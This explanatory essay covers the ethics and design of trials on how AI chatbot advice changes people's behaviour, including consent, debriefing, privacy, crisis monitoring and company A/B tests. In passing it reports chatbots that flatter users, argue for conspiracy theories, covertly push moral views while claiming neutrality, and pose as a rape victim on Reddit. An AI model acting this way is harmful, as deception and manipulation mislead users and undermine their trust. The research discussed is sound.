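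Even a sincere apology may not repair much. In the restorative justice trials, apologies increased greatly, but forgiveness increased only slightly, and the increase was barely detectable. The researchers could compare forgiveness between groups only in London. Victims assigned to a meeting blamed themselves for the crime as much as the others did, though they had less desire for violent revenge. Apologising can also hurt the person who does it. *Empathy expectations* asked people to recall a time when they had apologised wholeheartedly and either were or were not forgiven. More empathic people reacted worse to not being forgiven.

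To judge the advice, researchers could ask independent raters to read what Ruth wrote before the chat and decide whether she owed her sister an apology. The researchers could then check whether a chatbot increased apologies only in cases where most raters thought one was due. But the raters would see only Ruth's side, and people tend to leave things out when they describe their own quarrels.

Researchers should also measure the consequences directly. Three and six months after the chat, they could ask both sisters how they get on, whether they feel safe with each other and whether Ruth regrets what she did. After a resignation, they could ask about income, work, stress and the effect on the household. As in the other trials, they should compare everyone in each group, not just the people who apologized or resigned.

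Levitt's method of dividing the difference in happiness by the difference in the share of people who acted would be less reliable for a chatbot, because a kind conversation can lift someone's mood even if they never apologise. Comparing the groups' average outcomes is still fair, but it takes many people. Suppose a chatbot leads 5 more people in every hundred to apologise, and each of them ends up 2 points happier on a ten-point scale. The group's average rises by only 0.1 points. If ratings vary about as much as they did in Levitt's study, a trial would need roughly 10,000 people per group to detect that rise, more than ten times as many as it would need to detect the increase in apologies.

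People's own judgments also need checking, because someone who has left a partner has a reason to believe the decision was right. Levitt compared participants' ratings of their happiness with their friends' ratings and found similar gaps between those who had made an important change and those who hadn't (1.3 and 1.4 points at six months). Participants therefore don't seem to have exaggerated, though there were too few friends' reports to test the effect of the coin itself. As 80,000 Hours notes, the experiment also didn't measure the effects on partners, children or colleagues. The people who broke up may have been happier six months later, but Levitt didn't survey the partners they had left.

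## Which of these studies is it ethical to run?

Giving harmful AI advice to a random half of people in a crisis would be the most direct way to learn what it does to them, but no ethics committee should approve such a trial. When Luettgau and colleagues tested personal advice in the UK, they blocked harmful replies before anyone could read them, and they studied the general public rather than people in crisis. These choices protected participants, but they also mean the trial can't show how dangerous an unfiltered chatbot is. Most studies of what people do after talking with an AI involve a milder version of this conflict.

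### When may researchers give people worse advice?

The usual test in medicine is *equipoise*, which means real uncertainty about which condition in a trial is better. If researchers know that one condition is worse, they can't assign people to it without sacrificing those people's interests. Individual researchers nearly always have a hunch, so the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1987 that the test should be whether experts disagree among themselves. By that standard, a researcher who suspects that affirming chatbots damage relationships can still run a trial if other experts doubt it.

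Experts seem to disagree about much personal advice. To build their filter, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rate AI advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Agreement between these experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some might tell Ruth to apologise at once and others to wait. But experts agree that it is harmful to tell someone with diabetes to stop taking insulin.

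Sometimes researchers still don't know after a trial which patients were better off. Chen and colleagues say they can't rule out that some of the prescriptions their chatbot prevented were appropriate, or that the extra tests cost money without helping anyone. Since this was uncertain even after the trial, it was reasonable to assign patients at random.

Researchers can partly justify testing sycophantic advice by pointing out that millions of people already get it. The affirming chatbot in the *Science* experiments endorsed users about as often as ordinary GPT models did, so a participant who would have asked ChatGPT anyway lost little by talking to it. But a participant who would otherwise have called a sensible friend may have lost more. This argument also can't justify testing a chatbot that is worse than any on the market.

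A better solution is to give a randomly chosen half of the participants a less sycophantic version of the chatbot they already use, while the other half keep the current version. Comparing the two groups still shows what difference sycophancy makes, and nobody gets worse advice than they would have got outside the study. But this design can't show what effect a chatbot built by a fraudster would have.

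Some researchers study that kind of AI by briefly misleading people and then correcting the false information, a step called *debriefing*. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone who talked with this AI completed a corrective debriefing before leaving.

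Debriefing is less suited to studies of behaviour, because researchers have to wait until participants have acted before correcting what they were told. By then, a participant may have sent her sister an angry letter. Researchers could compromise by delaying the correction only when the likely actions are easy to undo.

Researchers should also check that the debriefing worked. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot had instructions to present itself as neutral while pushing people's moral ratings in a direction it did not reveal. If a chat of about five minutes can have a lasting effect, a short explanation afterwards may not fully reverse it.

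### What the UK trial's filter left unknown

The filter in the UK trial let the researchers count harmful replies without exposing anyone to them. After the study, they reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. At that rate, about 9,600 of every million people who had a similar unfiltered conversation would see one.

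The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only replies that the filter caught. The filter was right 96% of the time on test examples that were clearly safe or clearly harmful. The trial can't show whether people would have followed the harmful advice, because nobody read it. Even if they had, 22 people would have been too few to study.

The larger gap is that the trial did not include people like those in the most worrying reports, who were distressed and talked to a chatbot for weeks. Each participant had one 20-minute conversation. Luettgau and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that AI advice is generally safe. They also did not vary how serious people's problems were or how much was at stake in the advice, and say that doing so would be "ethically very challenging". Researchers therefore have to study people in crisis mostly through chat logs, natural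 experiments and case-control studies, which are weaker at showing cause.

### How much must participants know?

If researchers told Ruth they were studying whether flattery stops people from apologising, she might apologise just to show that flattery doesn't work on her. Concealing the purpose avoids this problem, but it also takes away some of her choice about whether to take part.

Full disclosure doesn't always spoil a study. Levitt's participants knew that a coin toss had decided their recommendation, but the recommendation still affected what they did. In most trials of AI advice, researchers can at least tell people that they will talk to one of several chatbots, that some agree with users more than others, and that they will learn later which one they had.

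For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. It showed some of them fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones, then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand. When the results came out in 2014, many people were angry despite the tiny effect, because Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. The researchers argued that users had agreed to the company's data policy when they joined. But hardly anyone reads that policy, and agreeing to it gave users no way to know they were in an experiment or to refuse. Cornell University, where one of the researchers was a professor, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The lead researcher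 later apologised for the anxiety the study had caused.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich concealed even more. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers posted 1,783 comments and falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

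The researchers admitted that they had broken the forum's ban on AI comments. They said that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the ban. They also said they had checked every comment for harm.

Other researchers have studied similar questions without concealment. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from the same forum, but with recruited testers rather than unwitting users, according to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025). *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that the bot had this effect even when people knew it was an AI. In the *Science* experiments, too, an affirming reply influenced people just as much when they thought an AI had written it. None of these studies can show how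 people respond when they believe they are hearing from a rape survivor, but that is also the hardest deception to defend.

The concealment also produced little evidence about behaviour. The researchers measured persuasion by whether users publicly credited a comment with changing their view, which is an in-chat reaction, so the study could not show whether anyone later acted on the new opinion.

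The university's ethics committee had raised concerns in advance. According to a Washington Post article by Ho (2025), it had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" but added that its decisions were not legally binding.

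After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the project's leader. It said that it would not try to block publication, that the risks were minimal and that the findings were important. The researchers later chose not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was making formal legal demands. Swissinfo reports that the committee plans stricter reviews and will coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. It also reports that a data protection commissioner is concerned the researchers may have broken the law by profiling users.

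Minimal risk is a weak justification for studying people without asking them. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says taking part in a study is a service to science, so participants have to know about the risks "even if those risks are low".

The experiment could also harm people who never replied to a bot. If members can't trust that they are talking to people, they may stop discussing anything personal. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI's comments, points out that ethics rules built around individual consent can miss this kind of harm. It suggests that future guidelines may need to make researchers consult communities and disclose AI authorship, and ban them from using false identities in such forums. The forum's moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

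### Two trials that asked

Foote and colleagues wrote to the moderators of 58 Reddit communities before sending chatbots to users who had posted abusive comments, and discussed the risks and benefits with those moderators who were interested. Four moderators responded with interest, and seven communities eventually took part. The university's ethics board approved the trial. Each user got a message that identified the sender as a researchers' bot, linked to more information and asked them to reply "yes" if they wanted to take part.

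Asking for permission may have skewed the sample, since the seven communities may differ from the ones that stayed out, and only 12% of the users accepted. The disclosure was also incomplete. In the invitation, the researchers described the project as a study of "chatbot design", but the aim given in the chatbot's instructions was to test whether conversations make people post less toxic content. Someone who didn't open the link might not have realised that researchers would examine their comments for the next month. Still, participants knew they were talking to a bot and could choose to ignore it, unlike the users of r/ChangeMyView.

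Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked for consent in two steps. At the start, 183 people agreed to be randomly assigned either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The researchers waited until the final interview to ask the chatbot group whether they would share their conversations, because people who expect someone to read their chats may write differently. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health.

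Asking at the end is better for participants because they know exactly what they would be handing over. But people with the most private conversations may refuse, so the logs that researchers receive could be unusually tame. Participants also had to answer in a live interview with a researcher who had been checking their work for three weeks, which may have made it harder to say no. An online form that the interviewer never sees would put less pressure on them.

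The chats may not have been entirely natural either. Participants had to upload screenshots from the start and end of each session to prove they had taken part, so they knew researchers would see some of what was on their screens.

### The people who never agreed to take part

A participant can consent to a trial, but the AI's advice may lead her to send an angry letter to her sister, who hasn't consented. The same problem arises for a partner, an employer or a doctor whom a participant treats differently because of the advice.

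In Levitt's coin-toss experiment, people tossed a coin 1,686 times to help decide whether to end a relationship. A toss in favour of ending it raised the share who did so within two months by 16.7 percentage points. If everyone responded like those who answered the survey, and half of the tosses favoured a break-up, about 140 relationships ended that would have lasted at least two months with the opposite result. The coin toss may have kept a similar number of other couples together, but the people whose partners left them after a toss may never have heard of the experiment that helped cause the break-up.

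Researchers can't ask everyone a participant might affect for consent. It would also let those people veto Ruth's choices, and she is free to take bad advice about her sister from anyone she likes. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 guideline for trials that randomise whole groups, offers a more practical rule. It counts people as research participants if researchers intend the intervention for them, directly target them by changing their surroundings, contact them to collect data, or obtain identifiable private information about them. By this rule, the sister becomes a participant when researchers send her a survey, and possibly earlier if they store what Ruth wrote about her.

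In 2000, US officials suspended research at Virginia Commonwealth University after a man complained that a questionnaire sent to his adult daughter asked about his health, including whether he had been depressed. Among other criticisms, the officials said the ethics board had not considered whether relatives were research subjects too.

The doctors in the Chinese hospital trial have a stronger claim than most third parties, because Chen and colleagues randomised them, surveyed them and analysed their prescribing. A table that linked a named doctor's attitudes to his prescriptions could damage his career, so researchers should report such results only for groups of doctors. An employer has a weaker claim, because workers have a right to resign and asking the employer's permission would reveal that someone was thinking about it.

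The best way to protect partners and relatives is to limit what the chatbot may do, such as by instructing it not to tell anyone to end a relationship. Researchers can also exclude people who describe violence or threats. But a trial with these precautions can't show how an ordinary chatbot affects the most fragile relationships, where its effect on a partner may be greatest.

### Chat logs and medical records

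A chat about a family quarrel can contain medical information about someone who isn't in the study. Ruth's does, because the quarrel is about her mother's care. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data extra protection, and the EU's highest court has ruled that this protection covers facts from which someone could infer a health condition. Researchers need a specific legal ground to use these data, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the research with safeguards. Ruth can consent only for herself. Researchers may not have to notify her mother if doing so would take disproportionate effort, but they still have to protect her data.

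When researchers replace names with codes, anyone who holds the key can still identify the patients. Even without the key, a linked record can identify someone. The main analysis of the hospital trial covered 11,666 visits to 117 doctors over 32 days, or about three visits per doctor per day. If a research file listed the doctor and the date, a colleague who knew when a patient had seen which doctor could narrow the search to about three records. The patient's age and sex would often show which record was theirs, and the colleague could then read what the patient had told the chatbot. Researchers can reduce the risk by replacing dates with the number of days since the chat and removing the doctors' identities before they share a file.

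Conversations are harder to anonymise than tables of data. Foote and colleagues planned to release their anonymised chats publicly, but in the first half of their trial, the chatbot quoted each user's removed comment. If a released transcript still contained the quotation, someone might find the comment in an archive of Reddit posts and learn the username. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which used two such archives, paraphrased all its examples and left out usernames and community names. Paraphrasing works for a few examples, but it would make a collection of chats useless for studying wording. Researchers who need the original text can share it only with people who sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

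People who post publicly may not expect researchers to study their posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who retracted a paper after it distressed the community they had studied. The article also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review.

European law makes it easier to reuse personal data for research than for most other purposes. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will add a permit system for reusing health data. Most of its rules on reuse are due to apply from 2029. Researchers will work with the records in a secure computing environment and may not try to identify anyone. The regulation also forbids using the data for advertising or to set someone's insurance premiums.

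Long studies depend on reusing participants' data, because the most interesting outcome may occur years after the chat. Researchers can ask for permission at the start, naming the records they will check and the date they will stop. They should also say which company processes the conversation. Before participants consented, Luettgau and colleagues told them that no chats would remain outside the researchers' own secure storage.

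### When a log shows that someone is in danger

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a trial in which 2,000 people talk to a chatbot would include about three such people in a week. The researchers need to plan how they will respond before the first conversation, even if the study has nothing to do with mental health. In the Reddit trial, which was about manners online, one user told the chatbot about being lonely, having no one to talk to and feeling traumatised by rejection.

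How researchers can help a user in crisis depends on when they see the chat. In a live trial, they can show the user a crisis number and ask a clinician to call. With a donated chat history, the crisis may have passed two years ago, but the donor may still be at risk, and researchers usually know how to reach them. With anonymous logs, researchers can't reach the user, and only the company could have helped, when the conversation took place. Guingrich and Graziano collected chats only at the end of the three weeks. Until then, they saw only screenshots from the start and end of each session, which participants uploaded once a week, so they could easily have missed a crisis or noticed it days late.

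Participants should know in advance whether someone will read their chats, how soon, and when the researchers would break confidentiality. This may make some people more guarded, but otherwise they may assume that nobody is reading or that someone would come to help. A trained person should check any automatic warning before anyone calls the police. For example, the model that looked for depression in donated ChatGPT histories was wrong about two-thirds of the people it flagged.

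Intervening when participants are in crisis can also distort a trial's result. Suppose a trial tests whether a chatbot leads people to see a mental-health professional, with 1,000 people in each group and 20 in each group in crisis. Researchers read the chatbot group's logs and phone its 20, and 10 of them see a professional when they otherwise would not have. The control group has no logs, so nobody phones its 20. The calls raise the chatbot group's rate by 1 percentage point, even if the chatbot had no effect.

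A fairer approach is to give both groups the same short questionnaire on the same days, respond to worrying answers in the same way, and keep everyone in the analysis. The trial then measures a chatbot's effect on people who, unlike most users, have a safety net. If the outcome being studied is a crisis, researchers can count how many people in each group needed help, much as the UK team counted the harmful replies it blocked.

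The UK trial also shows why safety monitoring needs a control group. At the follow-up, about 6% to 8% of participants in each condition had clearly worsened on a short questionnaire about depression or anxiety. The rate was much the same among people who had only talked about their hobbies. Without that comparison, the worsening could have looked like a reason to stop the study. All participants received information about mental-health support at the end of each session.

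### Tests that companies run on their users

A university researcher who wants to vary how a chatbot responds to people in unhappy relationships normally needs an ethics board's approval, but a company can usually make the same change for a random group of its users without that approval. The main US rules on human research, called the Common Rule, cover work that federal agencies run or fund, though many universities apply similar standards to all their research. Separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices. A company that tests its own chatbot with its own money generally falls outside both sets of rules.

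Companies still have to obey European data protection law, but they can sometimes rely on a "legitimate interest" in improving a product instead of consent. A legitimate interest is not enough for health data. The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Neither law requires an independent board to approve each ordinary test before it starts.

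The best argument for letting companies test freely is that they would often otherwise release changes to everyone untested. If a new version of a chatbot is harmful, it is better for 1% of users to get it first. Requiring a lengthy review of every small change could also lead companies to run fewer tests without making fewer changes. But in surveys published in 2019, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that many people objected to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone.

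This argument works only if the test is designed to detect harm, and OpenAI did not set up its A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update to detect sycophancy. A company also has a financial interest in versions that keep people talking, and it can withhold unwelcome results. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that promotes ethical research on technology, says people deserve to know when a scientist or company has systematically influenced their lives. It points to the transparency provisions in Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act as a possible model.

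A company could send only its most important tests to an outside ethics panel, with a deadline of a week or two. These would include changes to how a chatbot answers someone who wants to leave a partner or stop taking a medicine, since such tests are much closer to the trials that universities review than a change to the colour of a button, which needs no ethics review.

Failing to study these effects can also harm people. Suppose that 10 million people ask a chatbot about a friendship, that 2% of them would end the friendship anyway, and that a new version raises this to 2.1%. Releasing it would end 10,000 extra friendships. A trial would need about 320,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the trial itself would end about 320 extra friendships. No university could easily recruit that many people, so often only a company can study these effects.

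The same numbers weaken the claim that companies can't ask for consent. The trial needs 640,000 people in all, so the company could invite all 10 million users to join a study and answer a question about the friendship a month later. About 6% of them would need to agree and reply, and 12% accepted the unpaid invitation on Reddit. The volunteers might differ from other users, but everyone in the study would have chosen to join.
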